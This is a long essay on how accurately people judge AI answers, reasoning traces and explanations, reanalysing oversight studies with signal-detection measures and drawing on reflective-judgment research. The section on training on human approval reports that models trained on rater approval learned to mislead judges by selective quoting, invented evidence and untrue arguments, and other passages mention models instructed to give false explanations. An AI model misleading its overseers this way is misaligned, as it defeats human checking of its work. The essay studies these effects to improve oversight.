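| Summary of trace | 62 of 96 (64.6%) | 50 of 96 (52.1%) | 56.2% | 0.32 (−0.04 to 0.68) | −0.21 |
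| One-sided post-hoc | 72 of 96 (75.0%) | 56 of 96 (58.3%) | 58.3% | 0.46 (0.09 to 0.84) | −0.44 |
| Two-sided | 65 of 96 (67.7%) | 45 of 96 (46.9%) | 60.4% | 0.54 (0.18 to 0.90) | −0.19 |

For the reasoning trace, z(0.760) is 0.71 and z(0.552) is 0.13. Their difference, d′, is 0.58, and the cut-off, half their sum with the sign reversed, is −0.42. For the two-sided explanation, d′ is 0.54 and the cut-off is −0.19. So the readers who saw the trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who saw both sides of the argument, but were more willing to accept either kind. With the same d′ but the two-sided group's cut-off, the trace readers would have accepted about 68% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, almost exactly what the two-sided group did.

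Readers of the two-sided explanations and readers of the summaries all accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than readers who saw the answer alone. The paper cites this result for the two-sided explanations to support its claim that only they help, but the same result for the summaries doesn't fit that claim.

The uncertainty is the bigger problem, and it affects the recalculation as much as the original claim. The gap in d′ between the trace and the two-sided explanation is 0.04, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.56, so either could be considerably better. Even their difference in bias, 0.23, has an interval that just includes zero (−0.03 to 0.49). And neither is clearly better than no explanation: the advantage over the answer alone is 0.38 for the trace and 0.34 for the two-sided explanation, and both intervals start below zero. The true ranges are probably wider still, because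 these calculations treat every judgment as independent, when each person made eight and half the problems were the same for everyone. On the same simplifying assumption, a study would need over 100 people in each condition to have a good chance of detecting differences of this size. (Another of the paper's tables gives slightly different rates, apparently because it includes a few more people. Using those instead changes no d′ by more than 0.07.)

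Still, readers of the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, which is what an overseer wants if accepting a wrong answer does serious harm. But telling readers to be stricter might achieve the same thing. The paper's example suggests why the explanation might mostly make readers more cautious. The AI has correctly solved an integral, and the case against its answer lists mistakes that somebody could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half. The list is not evidence that the AI made any of these mistakes, and a similar one could be written just as easily about any other answer.

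Accuracy also varied with how well readers thought they knew the problem. Readers who said they couldn't solve it were most accurate with the trace (58.9%, against 56.7% with the two-sided explanation). Those who thought they might solve it with more time were most accurate with the two-sided explanation (64.0%). Those who said they knew the answer scored 80.0% with no explanation and 61.5% with the two-sided one. Each condition had 25 people, so these subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions.

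### False trust

Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is probably the figure a manager would ask for. It was 47.3% for the answer alone, 43.9% for the one-sided explanation, 43.6% for the summary, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation. Every kind of explanation therefore came with less false trust than no explanation. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but these increased acceptance, not false trust.

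False trust counts only the answers a reader accepted. Someone who accepts one obviously correct answer and rejects the rest has no false trust but is useless as an overseer. False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the trace readers had behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, their false trust would have fallen from about 42% to under 4%, with no improvement in their judgment.

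### Confidence and helpfulness

Overseers can escalate cases they are unsure about, so it matters whether their confidence matches their accuracy. Well-calibrated readers are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better: a judgment made with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

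The caseworker who accepts everything can do very well on calibration and Brier score by knowing how often the system is right, without being able to judge individual cases. If the system is right 95% of the time and the caseworker is 95% confident every time, calibration is perfect and the Brier score is 0.0475, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

Yao's 2026 master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, uses the Brier score alongside other measures. People judged whether short news items were true, saw the AI's verdict and then judged again. When the AI was wrong, their final judgment agreed with it about 61% of the time, whether they saw only the verdict or also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Yao concludes that no single measure can capture the quality of an explanation.

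Asking readers whether an explanation helped them is even less informative. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, against 56.5% for the reasoning trace. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards, so it was not a record of how R1 reached its answer. Readers accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%).

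### Appropriate reliance

Many researchers on AI-assisted decisions want to know whether the AI's advice changed anyone's mind for the better. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed the best-known measures for this. The reader first answers without help, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out the two formulas:

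- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the reader was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the reader switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the reader stuck with the right answer.

For yes-or-no questions, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, restricted to cases where the reader initially disagreed with the AI. If a reader switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where the AI is right and keeps their own in 70% of the cases where it is wrong, the hit rate H is 0.6, the false-alarm rate F is 0.3, and sensitivity, d′, is about 0.78. A change in bias can shift both RAIR and RSR, so reading them separately can make one effect look like two. *Evaluating the Influences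 of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed important features, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The simplest reading is that examples made people readier to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

A single score covering both correct and incorrect advice can hide a general increase in acceptance, which raises the score whenever the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But readers overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

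RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the reader and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the reader relied on the AI in those cases. This omission is serious for an overseer, though, because the most dangerous case may be the one where the caseworker already suspects undeclared wages and the AI wrongly agrees. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning. The measures also need the reader's initial answer, and a caseworker with forty files may never form one before reading the recommendation.

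In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to defining appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They point to studies where people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but most of their losses came from accepting its mistakes, which suggests they relied on it too much. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. This is similar to separating c from d′, with the advantage that it weights each error by its consequences. It still requires the reader's own answer to every case, and someone has to assign a value to each outcome.

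### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's behavior on new inputs. Mayne and colleagues' test measures this with AI models as the readers, and researchers can run the same kind of test on people.

Unlike acceptance rates, this measure gives evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation that cites income when the address decided the claim should lead the caseworker to wrong predictions when the address changes. But the measure doesn't test whether the reader can recognize a mistake. A caseworker might learn that the system treats any regular payment as wages, correctly predict that it will refuse a claimant whose sister sends her money every month, and see nothing wrong with the refusal. Yao describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which greater transparency made people better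 at simulating a model but not consistently better at detecting its errors. Yao also describes research by Hase and Bansal in which people's ratings of explanations did not reliably predict how much the explanations helped them simulate the model.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

Counting hits and false alarms requires a ground truth, an independent record of which cases were good or bad. Answer correctness is easy to score, at least for exam problems, which have an answer key. Argument quality is harder to score because an expert has to mark every explanation, and the two human reviewers in Li and colleagues' study of computer security agreed only moderately. Scoring faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as the hint tests.

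Most studies assess people's reliance on AI advice by whether the answer was correct, without separately considering whether the explanation was. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this reliance. Sixteen used the accuracy of people's final decisions, and the main reliance measures, including RAIR and RSR, also depend on whether the AI's answer was correct. The exception they describe is work by Morrison and colleagues, who also considered incorrect explanations of correct answers and correct explanations of incorrect ones. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about doctors or safety staff.

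Scoring readers only on whether they judge the answer correctly can penalize the skill that explanation-based oversight needs. One of the invented models in the Huhulian problem subtracts 24 from 30, gets 6, and picks 7.2% because it is the nearest option. Since 7.2% is correct, a reader who rejects it after seeing that the reasoning is nonsense is marked wrong, while a reader who doesn't follow the working at all but finds 7.2% plausible is marked right. Palod and colleagues' figures have the same limitation, because they measure how well people judged R1's answers with the help of its explanations, and nobody assessed whether the explanations were sound.

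A better experiment would include sound and unsound explanations for both right and wrong answers, and readers would be asked about the reasoning separately from the answer. An easier improvement is to ask readers why they rejected something. Chen and colleagues did this with their AI overseers, and in 98% of the successful catches the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. Without that check, an overseer who objects to everything gets credit for catching every error.

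Some questions have no answer key. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and Langer and colleagues accept that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score how well people detect unfairness. Many of an overseer's hardest cases are ill-structured problems like these, which nobody can fully specify or settle with certainty. A researcher can still ask experts whether the reasons support the conclusion, but readers with different standards of justification might disagree with the experts for reasons that aren't simply errors. A reader's ideas about knowledge would presumably also matter most in these cases.

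Faithfulness raises a different difficulty. Suppose a researcher has established by experiment which explanations are faithful, but the unfaithful ones are worded identically, as in the two Huhulian explanations that read "24% of 30% is 7.2%". Readers who see only the text will accept both kinds at the same rate, apart from chance, so H equals F and d′ is zero however skilled the reader is.

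## How accurately people judge AI explanations

Real explanations usually contain clues that two identical sentences lack, such as an arithmetic mistake or a step that doesn't follow. Researchers have tested whether people can use such clues to tell which sentences influenced the model, whether the reasoning contains an error, and whether the answer is right. People spotted planted errors fairly often but mostly did little better than guessing on the other two tasks.

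### Which sentences mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced a later one. They used traces that two downloadable reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 grade-school math problems. They deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the later sentence again. The model ran without randomness, so only the deletion could have caused a change. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence counted as an influence. Another AI model compared the meanings, and a manual check of 200 sentences found no mistakes.

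Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, readers also saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This small advantage is probably not due to chance (the 95% range is about 27% to 31%), but even the best reader scored only 48%. On the standard conversion for four-option questions, 29% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15.

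Pooling the answers helped somewhat. On 25 of the questions, at least half the readers chose the same option, and that option was right 40% of the time, according to the paper's results section. The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions because 10 right answers make 40% and 11 make 44%. The majority choice was also right 40% of the time across a larger set of questions on which at least 30% of readers agreed. So the popular answer was probably better than a guess, but still usually wrong.

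Readers' backgrounds made no detectable difference. Those with a bachelor's degree scored 28% and those with a master's 29%. People who had seen reasoning traces before scored 29% and those who hadn't scored 30%. Frequent AI users did no better than occasional ones, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

This is weak evidence about epistemic level, because everyone had a degree, and a degree is only a rough guide to how someone thinks about knowledge and justification. Some readers also seem to have been better than others. If all 80 had been equally able, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points, but the actual figure was 8.6. Levy and colleagues did not identify what the better readers had in common.

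The paper's own example shows what the test rewards. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates are:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

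The correct answer is C, a filler sentence. Without it, the model begins its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". B is the natural choice because it contains the 60-meter figure, but without B the model still writes that each sprint is 60 meters, presumably because it can read the distance in the question.

The test counts a sentence as influential only if nothing else in the text can replace it. In another problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence multiplies 20 by 4. Most readers chose the earlier sentence that says Charleston has four times as many sheep, but the correct answer was the one that says Seattle has 20. The calculation needs both facts and the trace states each twice, so readers had little basis for choosing between them. Readers did better where one step clearly set up the next. When the target was "So, 16 divided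 by 4 is 4", most correctly chose "Let me calculate 25% of 16."

The test also measures influence on the next sentence, not on the answer. The models solved all 15 problems, and James's total would presumably have been 540 meters with or without the "Hmm". An overseer mainly needs to know what decided the answer. The caseworker in the benefits office needs to know whether the claimant's address decided the claim, but can do without knowing which phrase led the model to mention wages.

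Levy and colleagues argue that a trace can't be a faithful explanation unless readers can recognize these links between sentences. That seems too strong, since people can follow a colleague's argument without knowing why she made her points in that order. But the experiment counts against the idea that reading a trace amounts to watching the model think, because readers looked for logical connections when the model's next sentence often depended on something else.

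People were also more accurate on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The second figure is below chance, which suggests that something in those questions drew readers to the wrong sentence. With only about 25 questions per model, the difference may come from the questions rather than the models. A more useful test for overseers would ask people to pick out the sentences that affected the answer, which researchers can identify with the forgetting method that Zaman and Srivastava used.

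### Whether the reasoning contains an error

People may still be able to check a model's argument when they can't reconstruct how it reached its answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 Americans who do small paid tasks online. Each participant saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and its verdict. They then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

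GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original reasoning, and two people checked that it contained no errors. The researchers left some of it unchanged and added one of three kinds of error to the rest. An omission removed a necessary step, a contradiction made the reasoning inconsistent, and a hallucination added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Half the verdicts matched human annotators' label for the situation, and half contradicted it. The table gives the share of readers who reported an error.

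| Reasoning shown | All readers | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

If a report of an error counts as a "yes" response and the false-alarm rate is 15.5%, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.7 for omissions. Readers in Palod and colleagues' experiment scored lower, at 0.2 to 0.6, when judging answers to exam problems they mostly couldn't solve. Park and colleagues' task was easier because it used everyday situations, each flawed explanation had one deliberate error, and the researchers asked about errors directly without requiring readers to say what the error was.

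Omissions are a particular worry because they may be the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues collected unedited reasoning from six models and had another model classify the errors. Two people checked a sample and confirmed 92% of the classifications. Omissions appeared in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Some of these may not be faults, since people also leave out obvious steps, and some readers may have filled the gaps without thinking. But suppose the benefits system reports that a household's income is over the limit and doesn't show how it calculated the limit for five people. Every sentence on the screen could be true, and the caseworker would still have to notice that a step was missing.

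The instructions given to reviewers may affect how well they detect omissions. The six models also detected omissions least often of all the error types. A prompt that described the types of error raised their detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, without changing the rate of false alarms. Park and colleagues didn't test this with people.

Readers reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the label. Most of them probably thought those verdicts were wrong, since their agreement averaged 2.5 on a seven-point scale for reasoning with no planted error, against 5.9 when the verdict matched the label. They caught 82% of planted contradictions when the verdict contradicted the label and 55% when it matched, but they also reported errors in clean reasoning far more often. Readers who disagreed with a verdict were more willing to report an error, but apparently no better at telling flawed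 reasoning from clean. Calculated separately for each condition, d′, which measures that ability, was lower when the verdict contradicted the label: 1.5 against 1.9 for contradictions, 1.4 against 1.8 for hallucinations and 0.6 against 1.3 for omissions.

This comparison is shaky because the 4% false-alarm rate comes from only a few people. It's also doubtful that all of the 27% were false alarms. "Clean" reasoning contained none of the three planted errors, but an argument for a verdict that most people reject may still weigh the considerations badly. The label records the annotators' consensus, and moral questions are often ill-structured problems. A reader who objects to a clean argument for a bad conclusion may have noticed a flaw that the experiment didn't count as an error.

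Higher trust went with poorer error detection (r = −0.45, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Agreement with the verdict also went with poorer detection, though less strongly (r = −0.29), and it was strongly correlated with trust (r = 0.82). Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust mainly reflects whether they like the verdict, and that they often overlook flaws when they like it.

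But sensible readers would also produce a negative correlation, because those who find an error should trust the system less than those who miss it. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99 out of 7. Those who reported none gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning. Everyone also answered the question about errors before rating trust, so some may have lowered their rating just to be consistent. Park and colleagues accept that their results don't show that agreement makes people pay less attention. The ratings don't suggest blind trust either, since average trust was below the midpoint of the scale even for clean reasoning.

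Readers both missed the error and gave a high rating (5 or more) for agreement or trust in 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of hallucinations. These are the more useful figures for oversight.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, with words like "clearly" or "perhaps". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Park and colleagues describe this as confidence suppressing scrutiny. However, the three rates seem to include cases where the reasoning was clean, because they average about 46%, which is close to the average for all four rows of the table (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). If so, a confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without necessarily changing how well they could tell flawed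 reasoning from clean reasoning.

### Whether the answer is right

In most experiments, readers judge the AI's answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

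The researchers scored readers by the chance that they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and readers scored 59% to 60% (d′ of 0.3 to 0.4). The models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, scored 75% to 78% (d′ of about 1). Those probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely mistakes that readers didn't get from the explanations.

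Most readers lacked the knowledge to fill that gap themselves. When they answered the multiple-choice questions, their answers matched the AI's 82% of the time. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the AI's answer, because on the questions where they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of different lengths. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 54% with the longest explanations and 57% with the shortest, and the data provide moderate evidence that there is no real difference. People were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure", so an explanation can help if its stated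 uncertainty matches the model's real chance of being wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Readers saw an AI's answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both, and then gave their own answer. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations by arguing for a given answer, right or wrong, so the explanations were one-sided and post hoc. In the table, readers "accepted" the AI's answer if they gave the same one. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published percentages.

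| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

In the top two rows, d′ is negative because readers accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. We can therefore learn little about ordinary questions from the d′ values themselves, but the differences between rows are informative.

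Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever the AI said (c fell from −0.61 to −0.86). The gain in their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones was small and uncertain (d′ rose by 0.17, with an approximate 95% range from −0.1 to 0.5). Sources on their own raised d′ by 0.49 (0.2 to 0.8). These ranges treat every judgment as independent, although each person made several.

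The sources were real and mostly accurate, so a reader could click on one and find the right answer, but 189 of the 308 readers never clicked on any. People were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they had sources but didn't click, though this may be because careful people click more. Some readers treated the presence of links as a sign of reliability, which would be a poor rule with a system that cites bad sources.

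Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI said that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Readers accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. So contradictions helped, but most people still followed the AI, even though the explanations were short and spotting the contradictions took no specialist knowledge. Park and colleagues' readers reported 69.0% of contradictions, perhaps because the question about errors prompted them to look, but the two tasks are too different to be sure. Kim and colleagues also had only three inconsistent explanations, each for a different question, so the questions themselves might account for the gap.

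Deliberately false explanations can be hard to notice. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the suggestions in 11 styles. In some, the model explained its reasoning before or after the headline, and in others it was instructed to give a false explanation. People who rated the responses one at a time trusted the assistant about equally across styles, with average ratings close to 4 out of 5, but they ranked the false explanations lower when they compared responses side by side.

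The one-at-a-time ratings are closer to an overseer's job. But a headline has no right answer, and the experiment measured how much people said they trusted the assistant, not whether they could identify a false explanation. Sharma and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that the other explanations accurately described the model's reasoning. The rankings show that people could see some difference between the texts, but not that they could recognize an unfaithful explanation that a model had written without being told to lie.

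### Training on human approval

The best-known evidence that training on raters' preferences can make a model's mistakes harder to catch comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, rewarding outputs that automatic stand-ins for human raters scored highly. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

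For the story questions, 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could see the full story, typically several thousand words long, and the model's argument for its choice. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of its wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. With the first version, readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence and build arguments that were consistent but untrue.

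The programming results came from ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the models were trained. The trained models wrote programs that were harder to read, and even partly wrong programs passed the simple tests the students tended to write.

A later examination of the code casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the model in training usually saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, saw none of the story. It therefore couldn't check whether an answer was right, and the model in training could learn only how to sound right.

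Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment for one version of the reward, using a newer model, step-by-step prompting and the full stories. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still didn't return. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead.

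The part of the original result that still stands is relevant to overseers, since real people accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned to please a judge who couldn't check the facts. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had deliberately limited the judge's information because human raters often face the same limits. Whether ordinary training has this effect depends on how often raters can't check the facts, which neither study measured.

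The models in that experiment were far weaker at arguing than current ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win large bonuses. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The study measured changes of opinion, not whether people came to believe something false, so it shows only that AI is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. This matters for oversight because an overseer who accepts an explanation for feeling convincing may be responding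 to the AI's skill at persuasion.

### Readers, tasks and models

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or other members of the public, who resemble lay users of chatbots more than caseworkers, doctors or safety staff. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study came closest to professionals at work, because they knew the subject and could test the output. They still misjudged almost a third of the programs before the training had any effect. But they were only ten students, so they can't represent everyone who reviews AI code.

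The results suggest that knowing the subject helps. Readers did best on everyday situations, where they could check the reasoning against a picture and common sense, and much worse on exam questions outside their field. A benefits officer who knows the income rules might therefore catch errors that a crowd worker would miss. The officer might not have an advantage on Levy and colleagues' task, though, where people with science and engineering backgrounds did no better than others.

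In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, the AI was also wrong on more than a third of the questions, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. A caseworker whose system is right 19 times out of 20 has less reason to stay alert and might catch a smaller share of the system's mistakes than these figures suggest.

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the small models that Wen and colleagues trained are several generations old, and newer models could make readers either more or less accurate. If newer models produce fewer contradictions, readers will lose one of the few clues that reliably helped them. But if the models' stated uncertainty becomes more accurate, readers could do better than they did with GPT-3.5.

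Levy and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 because outsiders can download these models, delete a sentence from a raw reasoning trace and run the model again. They couldn't do this with Claude or ChatGPT, so only the developers can test how well their safety staff read those models' traces.

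## How people's standards of justification develop

Some of Levy and colleagues' readers were better than others at picking out the sentence that mattered, and neither their degrees nor their experience with AI explained why. People also differ in epistemic level, and since the 1950s psychologists have studied how it changes between childhood and graduate school. Participants in these studies argued about topics like the building of the pyramids and the safety of food additives, never about an AI's reasoning, so the research can't show who will judge AI explanations well. But it does show how differently people decide what makes one account of an uncertain matter better than another, a judgment overseers constantly have to make.

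### Problems that logic can't settle

*Reflective Judgment* (King and Kitchener, 2004) calls a problem ill structured when nobody can fully specify it or settle it with certainty. One example is whether vaccinating health workers against smallpox does more good than harm. An algebra problem is well structured because it has one correct answer and a known way to reach it. The question about the Huhulians' televisions is also well structured.

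The benefits claim contains both kinds of problem. Adding up the household's income and comparing it with the limit is a well-structured problem. But suppose the claimant says the monthly payments are her sister repaying a loan, and there is no written agreement. If the rules exclude loan repayments from income, the caseworker can deduce that the payments don't count if they are loan repayments, but can't use logic alone to establish that they are. The caseworker has to decide how much weight to give an undocumented statement against a pattern of payments that looks like wages. King and Kitchener trace their idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1933 that reflective judgment begins when someone recognizes a doubt that formal logic alone can't resolve. The person then has to weigh their beliefs against the evidence.

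*The Reflective Judgment Model*, a University of Michigan web page, notes that a problem can be difficult without being ill-structured. The entrance-exam problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment were too hard for most participants, but each had a single right answer. Someone could be excellent at such problems and still not know how to choose between two experts who disagree.

### From Harvard to seven stages

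William Perry, an educational psychologist at Harvard, followed the thinking of male undergraduates there over 15 years in the 1950s and 1960s. His 1970 book, *Forms of Intellectual and Ethical Development in the College Years*, describes nine positions that students pass through. They begin by dividing claims into right and wrong, and expect their teachers to know which is which. When they find that teachers disagree, they conclude that everyone has a right to their own opinion. Later they think answers depend on the situation, but some are better than others. In the last positions they commit to their own views and remain ready to revise them.

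Perry set out to describe what Harvard students went through, and what he called commitment is partly a matter of character. Patricia King and Karen Strohm Kitchener, who began work in the late 1970s, focused on how people justify their beliefs about ill-structured problems. They interviewed people about disputed topics, including the pyramids, food additives, the accuracy of news reports and the origin of human beings, and used the answers to develop the seven-stage reflective judgment model. Stages 1 to 3 are pre-reflective, 4 and 5 are quasi-reflective, and 6 and 7 are reflective. The table condenses the descriptions in *The Reflective Judgment Stages*, another University of Michigan page.

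| Stage | View of knowledge | What justifies a belief | Sample of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain and concrete; people get it by looking | Nothing has to, because what people believe is simply what is true | "I know what I have seen." |
| 2 | Certain, though perhaps not available yet; it comes from the senses or from authorities | Agreement with an authority, such as a parent or teacher | "If it is on the news, it has to be true." |
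| 3 | Certain, or uncertain only for the time being | Authorities, where they have the answer; personal opinion, where nobody has it yet | "until then, it's just a guess" |
| 4 | Always somewhat uncertain, for instance because data go missing or people report them wrongly | Reasons and evidence, but each person picks them in their own way, for example to fit an existing belief | "I'd be more inclined to believe evolution if they had proof." |
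| 5 | Subjective, because everyone sees the evidence through their own perceptions and criteria | The rules of inquiry that apply in a particular context | "Other theories could be as true as my own, but based on different evidence." |
| 6 | A conclusion that a person constructs from several sources | Comparison of evidence and opinion across perspectives, along with the usefulness of the answer and the need to act | "There are degrees of sureness." |
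| 7 | The result of reasonable inquiry: the most probable answer for now, which new evidence may change | The weight of the evidence, how much an interpretation explains, and the risk and consequences of being wrong | "One can judge an argument by how well thought-out the positions are" |

Suppose two benefits officers disagree about the sister's payments, and a trainee has to decide whom to follow. At Stage 1, the trainee would hardly notice the disagreement, because it would seem obvious that the bank statements show wages. At Stage 2, the trainee would follow the senior officer. At Stage 3, the trainee would expect proof to turn up eventually and go with a gut feeling until then.

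A trainee reasoning at Stage 4 would give reasons for siding with one officer, but wouldn't claim that those reasons were better than the other officer's. At Stage 5 the trainee might notice that one officer thinks like a fraud investigator and the other like a social worker. Each officer's reasoning is convincing by the standards of that job, which makes it hard to choose. At Stage 6 the trainee would compare the two accounts, ask which explains more of the bank record, and settle on one because somebody has to decide the claim. At Stage 7 the trainee would also consider the consequences of a mistake in either direction, and could name the document that would change the decision.

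People who reason with pre-reflective assumptions don't distinguish ill-structured problems from well-structured ones. They assume that the loan problem, like the arithmetic problem, has an answer that somebody knows.

### When neither view can be proved

King and Kitchener illustrate Stage 4 with two interviews. In one, the interviewer asked whether either of two views was better. The respondent said it depended on your beliefs, since there was no way to prove either one. Asked whether one was at least more accurate, the respondent said they were "the same as far as accuracy". In the other interview, about human origins, the respondent said that scientists could get close to an answer but that nobody could draw a straight line from apes to humans, and so wouldn't call either view right or wrong.

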